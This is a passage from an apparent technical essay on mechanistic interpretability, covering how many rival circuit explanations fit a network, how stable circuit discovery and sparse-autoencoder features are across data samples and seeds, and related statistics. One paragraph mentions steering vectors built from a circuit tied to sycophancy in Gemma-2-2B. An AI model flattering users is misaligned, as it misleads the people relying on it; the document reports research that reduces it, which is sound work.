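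Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies. In one, they listed every subgraph and ran each with the rest of the network deleted. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates, keeping only interpretations that matched the activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

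In the other strategy, they started from a proposed algorithm and used interchange interventions, as in the test for carrying the one, to look for neurons that might hold its intermediate values. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect agreement. Both algorithms had such matches, so the test couldn't distinguish between them.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose as follows, leaving out networks with none:

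| Strategy | Two neurons per layer | Five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit, then interpret it | 38 | 910,000 |
| Propose an algorithm, then locate it | 8 | 3,700 |

Training one network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of valid circuits, at least up to four functions. A language model uses the same weights for many tasks, so it may have fewer alternative circuits than its size suggests. But the problem extends beyond logic gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

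The 85 circuits probably represent fewer than 85 rival mechanisms, because a perfect circuit often stays perfect if someone adds a connection that makes no difference, and the search would count both versions. Counting only minimal circuits would remove some of these variants. But many of the interpretations conflict because they assign different logic to the same neurons, and removing unnecessary connections doesn't settle which is right.

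The 85 circuits also all tie in Krickel's comparison if a researcher treats them as separate types and credits each with every right answer.

### Choosing between explanations

One response that Méloux and colleagues discuss is to make the tests stricter. Their circuit test compares only the final answer, and it deletes the rest of the network without measuring what the deleted parts normally do. They suggest that a better explanation should account for all of the network's internal states, or show that the excluded parts have no causal importance. For the "Mary" circuit, such a test would require researchers to explain the backup heads even though the name movers are enough for the right answer.

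Choosing the smallest circuit is a weaker remedy. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation, and in their experiments, selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation. They are more hopeful about combining several kinds of test, since an explanation that passes all of them is less likely to have passed by luck. They also accept that some ambiguity may be permanent, as in classical mechanics, where two formulations describe the world differently but predict the same results.

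The other reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. If two circuits give the same predictions and support the same interventions, an engineer can use either. I think this is right for many practical purposes, but the engineer has to say in advance what she wants to predict or change.

If two circuits predict different effects from disabling a neuron, a researcher can disable it and see which prediction fails. If the circuits differ only in the labels given to the neurons' intermediate values, the choice between them may not matter to her, but she has no grounds for claiming that the network uses one algorithm rather than the other.

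## Does a repeated analysis find the same circuit?

Two researchers can run the same search on the same model and task and report different edges because they drew different prompts. The network may use different edges on different prompts, or it may use the same edges on every prompt while the researchers' estimates vary, as two polls of the same voters do.

Real variation between prompts also makes the estimates vary. The edge in the earlier example matters on 20% of prompts but enters the circuit only if it matters on at least 25% of the sample. About 13% of analyses that use random samples of 100 prompts will include the edge, and almost none that use 1,000 will. The larger sample gives a more stable circuit, but the network is no more regular, because the edge still matters on 20% of prompts.

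### Measuring overlap

Researchers usually compare circuits by the ratio of shared to distinct edges, called the Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edges in common. It drops quickly as the overlap shrinks. Two 1,000-edge circuits that share 800 edges score 800/1,200, or 0.67. Differences in size also lower the index, so a 10-edge circuit wholly inside a 30-edge one scores only 0.33.

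Random circuits share some edges too. If each has $k$ edges out of $N$, they share $k^2/N$ on average. For 1,000 edges out of 32,000, that is about 31 edges, which gives an index of about 0.016. In general, if each circuit contains a share $p$ of the network's edges, the chance level is roughly

$$J_0 \approx \frac{p}{2-p}.$$

Two circuits of the same size share some edges by chance. Their Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, has an expected chance value $J_0$ of 0.18 if each circuit keeps 30% of the network's edges and 0.54 if each keeps 70%. Researchers can correct a measured similarity $J$ for this by reporting $(J - J_0)/(1 - J_0)$, which is 0 at chance and 1 for identical circuits.

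The correction matters most when studies measure overlap between different units. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, reports indices of 0.80 to 0.92 across three random seeds, but it compares components instead of edges. GPT-2 small has only 156 components (attention heads and MLP layers), compared with 32,491 edges in the usual graph. A circuit typically includes a much larger share of the components than of the edges, so high overlap between components is more likely to occur by chance.

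### Repeating the search on new data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery as an attempt to estimate a quantity from a sample. Each edge $e$ has an average effect over the whole task distribution,

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}\big[S(e, x, x')\big],$$

where $S$ is the effect of corrupting the edge on prompt $x$ with its value from prompt $x'$. Researchers estimate $\mu_e$ from a limited number of prompts and then apply a cut-off, which can turn a small error in the estimate into a different circuit.

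Suppose 100 edges score far above the cut-off and another 200 score right at it. Every analysis includes the 100 and, by chance, about half of the 200. Two analyses of the same network then share about 150 of 250 distinct edges, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.6.

Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP's quick estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. The effects therefore vary between prompts even when calculated exactly, and EAP's approximation adds more variation.

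They then ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using three tasks: the "Mary" task, completing a date range with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. They varied the data by bootstrapping, generating new datasets, and paraphrasing the prompts. A bootstrap draws prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

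| Change to the data | Jaccard index, all results | Jaccard index, five comparable cases | Circuit error, five comparable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 0.43 | 38% |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.75 | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.80 | 15% |

The last two columns average only the five model-task combinations with results for all three changes. This excludes verb agreement, which Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. GPT-2 small's agreement circuit is therefore also excluded. It had a perfect overlap of 1 because it consisted of a single edge.

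The comparison doesn't clearly support Méloux and colleagues' inference that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to rewording. New datasets also bring new sampling noise, so a bootstrap should give about the same overlap as new datasets of the same size. The large gap suggests the runs differed in some other way, perhaps in the number or source of the prompts. On the "Mary" task in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits were less stable and also much worse, with a circuit error of 66%, compared with 15% for new datasets.

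Changing the search settings also changed the circuit substantially. On the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges with a circuit error of 19%, and another gave a circuit of 10 edges with an error of 20%. The two circuits shared only 3 edges. On the "Mary" task in the same model, two settings gave circuits of 6 and 9 edges that shared a single edge, but both circuits gave a different answer from the model on 69% of prompts, so they are poor evidence about whether the network has a stable mechanism.

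The results were unstable but far from random. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once on the later-year task in GPT-2 small, the 330 resulting circuits together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. Seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

In another experiment, they corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the words. Here, too, the circuits depended on the amount of noise, and in GPT-2 small their overlap was most erratic at an amplitude of about 0.2. This is a different kind of instability because changing the amount of noise, like changing the kind of ablation, changes the question, so two different circuits may both be correct.

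Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. This is demanding for most circuits, since two circuits of 10 edges would have to share 9. But a single-edge circuit can pass easily, and an average doesn't show which edges are reliable. Publishing how often each edge appears would show this and take no extra computation.

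Better estimates can remove some of the noise. EAP-IG scores an edge by multiplying the total change in its activation by the average slope along the path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead multiplies the slope at each step of the path by the change in activation over that step, then adds the results. Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 in a step where the slope is 4 and by 0.1 in a step where it is 0. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 2, while the new method gives 3.6. The paper reports that circuits found from separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped as much as EAP-IG's or more, with similar faithfulness. Both methods were applied to the same networks, so the improvement must come from the estimates.

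### Comparing circuits within and between kinds of prompt

To test whether a network uses different circuits for two kinds of prompt, researchers can repeat the search on several separate samples of each kind. They then compare the average overlap between circuits from the same kind with the average overlap between circuits from different kinds. An overlap of 0.5 between kinds would suggest a real difference if the overlap within each kind is 0.9, but not if it is also 0.5.

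The sample sizes and cut-offs must be the same for both kinds of sample. The number of repetitions also matters, because each circuit appears in several pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. One solution is to shuffle the samples' labels and count how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. With five samples of each kind, there are 126 ways to divide them into two equal groups, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. With three of each, there are only 10 ways, so the p-value can't go below 0.1.

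Larger samples can also help distinguish estimation noise from real differences between circuits. In image-processing transformers, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that the overlap between repeated searches on one class of image rose steadily with the number of images, as expected if estimation noise made the searches differ. If two kinds of prompt really use different circuits, more data will raise the overlap within each kind, but the circuits found for the two kinds will still differ.

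Bayat Makou and colleagues made such a comparison on their token-copying task. They sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the training data, added a control set with words from all four, and ran ACDC on three samples of each. The last column of the table below shows the chance level for circuits of average size.

| Model | Edges in the circuit | Index, same band | Index, different bands | Index, random circuits |
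|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 31% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160M | 12% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-410M | 4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-1B | 9% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.01 |

In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits for rare and common words have an overlap of 0.366, but two circuits for equally common words overlap hardly more. The low overlap alone therefore doesn't show that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. The difference between the two overlaps is statistically reliable in every model, so word frequency slightly affects which edges ACDC selects.

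Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether even this small difference reflects a difference in function. They took the edges that ACDC had selected for only one band and added them to the edges common to all bands. The average gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own band, whereas specialised edges would have helped mainly with their own. To check that their method could detect a difference in function, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and the method distinguished the two. The method can't detect specialisation at particular token positions, because each edge is either in or out of the circuit at all positions.

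Wu and colleagues found a much larger difference when they varied the grammar. They searched GPT-2 small for a separate circuit on each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges between groups.

Noise can't easily explain that pattern, but the templates may not pose quite the same problem. Some end with the noun that determines the verb's form ("The books that the author"), so the information is already at the final word. In others ("The author from the cities"), attention heads have to move it there from earlier in the sentence. That difference might be enough to produce separate circuits.

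Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express a task in endlessly many templates. The number of templates alone doesn't establish this, since a manageable list of circuits could still cover the task if most new templates reuse one of a few. Their more practical warning is that changing a circuit may have unexpected effects on new wordings. In one case, they patched a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs, but on a different prompt it made the model favour singular ones.

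They also tested transformers trained to have few non-zero weights, which might have forced different templates to share a circuit. As the weights became sparser, the overlap between templates increased, but the overlap between unrelated tasks increased by a comparable amount. The templates may therefore have overlapped more only because fewer parts were available. Unrelated tasks are a useful baseline because their overlap, unlike that of random circuits, includes edges the network tends to use for almost everything.

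### Keeping only the components that survive resampling

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to guarantee that small changes to the data won't change which circuit a search finds. Their method works with any search algorithm and starts with a concept dataset, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles or 100 prompts for the "Mary" task.

1. Delete each example at random with probability $p_{\mathrm{del}}$, and run the search on what remains.
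2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the search selects each component (an edge or a unit of the network).
3. Include a component if the search selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of runs, and exclude it if the search rejects it in more than $\tau$. A statistical test allows for the limited number of runs.
4. Abstain on every other component, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

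The guarantee covers any combination of up to $r$ added, removed or replaced examples, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\mathrm{del}}} \right\rfloor.$$

To derive the formula, suppose someone replaces $r$ examples. With probability $p_{\mathrm{del}}^{\,r}$, a run deletes all the replaced examples, so the search receives the same data as before. The replacements can therefore change a component's selection rate by at most $1 - p_{\mathrm{del}}^{\,r}$. If the rate was above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as $\tau - (1 - p_{\mathrm{del}}^{\,r}) \ge \tfrac12$. Solving for $r$ gives the formula.

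For images, Anani and colleagues used $p_{\mathrm{del}} = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which gives $r = 1$. The guarantee therefore covers a change to only one of the 50 photographs, but another researcher would probably use 50 new ones. For language tasks, they deleted up to 99% of the prompts in each run and got $r$ values from 8 to 59.

Those larger values need care. If a run keeps each of 100 prompts with probability 1%, it keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs keep none. The result may depend heavily on how the search handles an empty dataset. In the other runs, the method mostly measures how often an edge is selected from one or two prompts, so it is closer to a test of regularity across inputs than a test of the estimate.

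The proof also guarantees less than Anani and colleagues claim. They state that a component's certified status can't change, but they prove only that the majority vote can't. With the image settings, one replacement could lower a selection rate from 95.1% to 55.1%. The component would still have a majority, but a new analysis would abstain on it and drop it from the circuit. Similarly, a component at 94% could rise above 95% and join the circuit, because the guarantee doesn't cover abstentions.

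The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and at least as accurate, including on data unlike the data used to find them. The image results below are for the classifier ResNet-101, and the language results are for GPT-2 small. Size is the share of the network's units or edges that the circuit includes.

| Test data | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, ordinary circuits | Accuracy, certified circuits | Size, ordinary | Size, certified |
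|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| Unusual poses, settings and weather | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| "Mary" prompts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| "Mary" prompts with distracting clauses | 98% | 99% | 100% | 80% | 49% |

The image accuracies are not evidence of faithfulness. Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. On the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the certified circuits were usually right where the full model was wrong, so they can't explain its answers. The language results are more convincing because the full model, like the circuits, was nearly always right.

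When Anani and colleagues repeated the search on the unusual photographs, certified circuits generally overlapped more with their original versions than ordinary circuits did with theirs. The method therefore seems to find a more stable set of parts than its guarantee alone would imply.

A stable set of parts may still leave out some of what the network does. In the circuit for digital watches, the units the method kept responded to watch faces and dials, while many of those it abstained on responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues regard hands and wrists as spurious cues. But if the network uses a wrist to recognise a watch in some photographs, an explanation of how it classifies those photographs should include the wrist.

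### Different edges, equal faithfulness

Circuits with few edges in common can be equally faithful if the edges that differ hardly matter, or if the network carries the same signal along several edges and each search keeps a different one. Bayat Makou and colleagues found signs of such duplication. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five sets of words recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, while the edges common to most of the sets recovered at least 99%. Keeping only the edges that every analysis finds can therefore stop a circuit from working, because no single duplicate appears every time. Keeping the edges that most analyses find is safer, and across repeated searches this raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

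Some uses of a circuit also average out the differences. *CircuitSteer* (2026) adds up features from a circuit to make a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For a circuit related to sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B, two samples of data gave circuits with an edge overlap of only 0.58. The resulting steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97 and reduced sycophancy by almost the same amount, so the differences in edges matter little if only the steering vector is needed.

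Unstable edges are therefore weak evidence that a network works irregularly, but they undermine any claim that a particular edge is essential, or that two circuits are different mechanisms because their edges differ. Equal faithfulness also doesn't show that two circuits work in the same way. *CircuitKIT* compared several methods on the "Mary" task and found one that was as faithful as the others but selected none of the standard heads for the task. This could mean that the model has a second route to the answer or that the test is too easy to pass.

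*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. It varied the search objective, ablation type, metric, prompts and other settings used to find circuits in GPT-2 small. The circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, but the agreement in what they did was close to chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This conflicts with Bayat Makou and colleagues' finding that different edges did the same job, perhaps because their study kept the search settings fixed for each model and changed only the words.

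Researchers who find two different circuits can check whether the circuits fail on the same prompts. If each circuit is right on 90 prompts out of 100, the two could favor the same name on every prompt, because they fail on the same ten, or different names on 20 prompts, because they have no failures in common.

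## When is a feature regular enough to count as one?

Many recent circuits, including attribution graphs, consist of features instead of attention heads. A label such as "word that begins with S" implies that a feature responds to that property regularly, and two rates show whether it does. Precision is how often the property is present when the feature fires, meaning that its activation is above zero. Recall is how often the feature fires when the property is present:

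$$\text{precision} = P(\text{property} \mid \text{fires}), \qquad \text{recall} = P(\text{fires} \mid \text{property}).$$

A feature can score high on one and low on the other. In this invented example, 500 of 10,000 words begin with S.

| Feature | Fires on S words | Fires on other words | Silent on S words | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 95 | 5 | 405 | 95% | 19% |
| Broad | 475 | 1,425 | 25 | 25% | 95% |

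Researchers often label a feature by reading the ten or twenty passages that activate it most strongly. Both features could pass this test, because the twenty strongest activations of each might all be on S words. For the broad feature, those twenty are about 1% of its activations and probably not typical of the rest. A random sample of its activations would give a fair estimate of precision, but no sample of activations can estimate recall, because it leaves out the words that did not activate the feature. To measure recall, researchers need another way to find the property, which is easy for first letters but much harder for something like "harmful request".

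Precision also depends on how common the property is. Suppose a feature fires on 90% of tokens with a property and 1% of tokens without it. If 10% of tokens have the property, precision is 91%. If 0.1% have it, precision is 8%. The feature can therefore seem to lose its meaning on a new dataset even though it fires on both kinds of token at the same rates as before.

### A neuron whose meaning changes with the dataset

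Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the sentences that most activate a neuron can follow different patterns in different text collections. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections, took one vector per sentence from the final layer, and read the sentences with the highest values for a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked what songs mean. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and coats. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

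Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, which nobody would propose as features. They did so in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A clear pattern in a direction's top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the direction means anything in particular.

Bolukbasi and colleagues think the patterns arise because BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction then tend to be neighbours, and therefore similar. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the same direction leads to different neighbours in each.

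Some directions kept their meaning across the novels and the Wikipedia passages. As a neuron's value rose, some words became steadily more common or rarer. This happened for 27% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages. About 6% of pairs showed the same trend in both, roughly twice what chance would give.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Researchers now usually look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Unlike the transcoders behind attribution graphs, an SAE reproduces its own input. It turns an activation vector $x$ into feature activations $f$, then turns those back into an approximation $\hat x$:

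$$f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and together the columns form the SAE's dictionary. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises feature activity with weight $\lambda$, so most features stay at zero on any one token. A TopK SAE omits the second penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations. Neither objective includes precision or recall for any property a person would recognise, though researchers hope that both will follow from sparsity.

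### A feature that misses the word "short"

Sparsity can lower recall. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested how well SAE features in Gemma-2-2B identify a word's first letter, a task where the right answer is known for every word. They compared the features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples.

In one SAE, feature 6510 seems to detect words that begin with S. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.81. Perfect precision with 68% recall would give that score. But the feature doesn't fire on "short", although a probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which fires on variants of "short", is active instead.

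Feature 1085 points about a fifth as much in the probe's "starts with S" direction as feature 6510 does. But its activation on "short" is about five times as strong, so it adds roughly as much of that direction to the residual stream. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect. They call this the absorption of the general feature by the specific one.

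It happens because the training objective penalizes the sum of the feature activations, weighted by $\lambda$. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and the activation on "short" is their sum. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction has to activate both at strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature that points halfway between them reproduces the same vector at strength $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. The merged feature causes no errors elsewhere, because "short" always begins with S.

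Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature, present 5% of the time, occur only alongside another, present 25% of the time. The SAE's feature for the more common one stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, so its recall was 80%.

Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, and more often in wider SAEs (those with more features) and in sparser ones. Changing the sparsity didn't make first-letter features reliable, because they tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features per token, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many.

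The model still represents the first letter of "short" in the usual direction, so the failure on "short" is an irregularity in the SAE's description. But it can make a circuit look irregular, because an attribution graph for spelling "short" might contain a different feature from the graph for another S word.

### Recall on newly written text

Most properties are harder to check than a first letter. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) estimate recall without naming the property. They collect 15 passages that activate a feature, ask a language model to write ten similar ones, and count how many of the new passages activate the feature.

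They applied this to an SAE with a million features, also trained on Gemma-2-2B. Most of the 2,061 features they tested scored well. But of the 1,347 that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. With only ten passages per feature, a feature whose true rate is 80% would score 50% or less about 3% of the time, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance, though chance is very unlikely to explain the 23.

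Poor imitations don't seem to explain the failures either. Human raters who didn't know which passages were real judged 62 new passages that had failed to activate their feature. They called 79% of these indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% for passages that did activate it.

Average recall fell from 92–94% in SAEs with 65,000 features to 85–87% in SAEs with a million. These figures are probably too high for features in general. Tian and colleagues left out features that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples, as well as those that often stopped firing on shortened passages. This excluded 79% of features in the million-feature SAEs. The new passages also imitate text on which the feature already fires, so they would seldom include an exception like "short", and feature 6510 might do very well on this test.

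### Two autoencoders trained on the same data

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, asked whether a second SAE would find the same features as the first. They trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 features, on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. The SAEs differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights.

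Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds. An algorithm paired the features one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether matched by encoder or decoder vector, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Chance matches are negligible at that level, since the closest of 32,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15.

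By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. The shared fraction fell with SAE width and rose with training time. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of these unshared features look meaningful. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its similarity to the feature paired with it in the other SAE was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

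### The case for a consistency standard

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue instead in *Position* that researchers should treat agreement between training runs as an essential test of an SAE, and that they can achieve it through good design. Researchers could then replicate each other's circuits and reuse labels instead of interpreting every new SAE from scratch. They would also have some reason to trust features from private data they can't inspect. Researchers who steer a model or remove knowledge from it already assume that the features they target are well defined.

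Their score is the average similarity under the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of two dictionaries with $n$ features each:

$$\mathrm{MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\cos(a_i, a'_{\pi(i)})\big|.$$

It is 1 if the dictionaries are identical apart from the order and scale of their features.

Song and colleagues also explain when separate runs should be able to agree. Only one dictionary fits the data, up to order and scale, if no two different combinations of at most $k$ features give the same vector, the SAE reproduces the data perfectly with $k$ features at a time, and the data contain enough different combinations. They tested this on artificial data with 16 known directions in 8 dimensions, three active at a time. TopK SAEs matched the true directions with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. Agreement between runs rose and fell with this score, which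 supports using agreement between runs as a measure when the true features are unknown.

Language models meet these conditions less well. SAEs reconstruct the models' activations imperfectly, and nobody knows the right $k$ or the right number of features. Song and colleagues gave their TopK SAEs both. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries for which the solution is unique.

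On real activations, TopK SAEs scored about 0.80. This doesn't necessarily contradict Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the 0.80 is an average similarity and the 42% is a share of features. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the features would pass the 0.7 cut-off. If every pair had a similarity of 0.8, all of them would pass. Researchers should report the whole distribution, or at least both the average and the share that pass the cut-off.

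The two papers disagree about which design is more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than standard ones did. A much larger experiment on GPT-2 supports their finding. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that each feature reappears in a new run, again with a cut-off of 0.7 but using only decoder vectors. Their main setup used 96 TopK SAEs. In the table, variance explained measures how well the SAE reproduces the activations, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature.

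| SAE design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features in at most 5% of runs | Features in at least 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91 | 86% | 0.6% | 76% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 12% | 50% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 4% | 60% |

Standard SAEs were the most consistent but had worse reconstruction, so a consistency score is hard to interpret without a measure of reconstruction.

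High agreement can also come from shared starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the public collection that Chanin and colleagues used, began from the same seed. This may partly explain why features in that collection match across layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) similarly attributes the gains of archetypal SAEs, a design meant to be more stable, to shared initialisation.

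A consistency standard would not detect absorption either, because the training objective favours absorption whatever the seed. Every run could produce a feature for words starting with S that fails to activate on "short".

### Artefacts or samples from a larger set

A feature that appears in only one SAE training run might be an artefact of that run, or it might be a real feature of the model that the other SAEs had no room for. In the second case, each SAE contains a different valid sample from a much larger set of features.

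If SAEs sample their features from a larger set, some features must be much easier to find than others. If all were equally easy, two SAEs that share 42% of their features would each have found about 42% of the set. The chance that eight other SAEs all miss a given feature would then be $0.58^8$, or about 1%, but Paulo and Belrose found that 35% of features were missed by all eight. If each hard feature had a 5% chance of appearing in a run, there would have to be at least 230,000 of them, seven times as many as the SAE can hold. Language may well contain that many rare patterns, but artefacts would produce the same counts.

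Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few "atomic" features. They prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE too small to represent all the atomic features approximately recovers the most common ones. A larger SAE should then keep those features and add rarer ones.

The tests used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger size. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26–59% of their features, whereas the directions found by a standard method for identifying the greatest variation usually had no overlap across datasets, and never more than 15%. The theory also predicts that a general feature lost to more specific ones should return once the SAE is large enough, which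 happened in some cases.

These results make it hard to dismiss SAE features in general as artefacts. They are weaker evidence about the features that appear in a single run, because the theory explains why SAEs agree. Under this theory, an ideal SAE of a given size would recover the same common features from any seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for their lower activity. This suggests that a typical unstable feature has little effect on the model.

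They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Few features were stable, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. A high-scoring description is therefore weak evidence that the model learned an unshared feature, such as the one for Supreme Court citations.

However, unstable features are not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs span much the same region of the activation space. They suggest that SAEs learn the same region in each run but use different directions to describe it. To check that this could happen, they generated data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

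That experiment shows that real features can look unstable when they are crowded into a few dimensions. GPT-2 is a less clear case because its unstable features have an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, or roughly 460 of 768 dimensions. Any two subspaces of that size must share at least 152 dimensions, so some of the agreement between regions is unavoidable.

The evidence suggests that features are unstable for more than one reason. SAE design clearly causes some of the instability, since TopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained the same share of variance in the same model but differed threefold in how many of their features almost never reappeared. Some of the remaining unstable features may be rare but real, and others may be arbitrary directions within a real region.

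A researcher whose circuit contains an unstable feature can train several more SAEs to see whether it reappears. If it reappears in some of them, it is probably rare but real. If it never does, she can find features in another SAE that together reproduce its direction and ablate that component on the same prompts. An effect similar to that of ablating the original feature would support a claim about that region of activation space, but not about the feature itself.

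## Does a circuit stay in place during training?

Because training changes a network's weights, a circuit may not last from one checkpoint to the next. Researchers follow circuits through training in two ways. They can find a circuit at one checkpoint and test the same nodes and edges at others, using each checkpoint's own weights. Or they can repeat the search at every checkpoint and compare the results. If $M_t$ is the model at checkpoint $t$ and $C_t$ is the circuit that a search finds there, the two methods track

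$$f(C_0, M_t) \quad\text{and}\quad J(C_0, C_t),$$

where $f$ is faithfulness and $J$ is the Jaccard index.

The two measures can give different results. Suppose one head copies the right name at the first checkpoint, and further training produces a second head that does so more strongly. A new search may keep only the second head, so the overlap falls even though the old circuit still works by itself.

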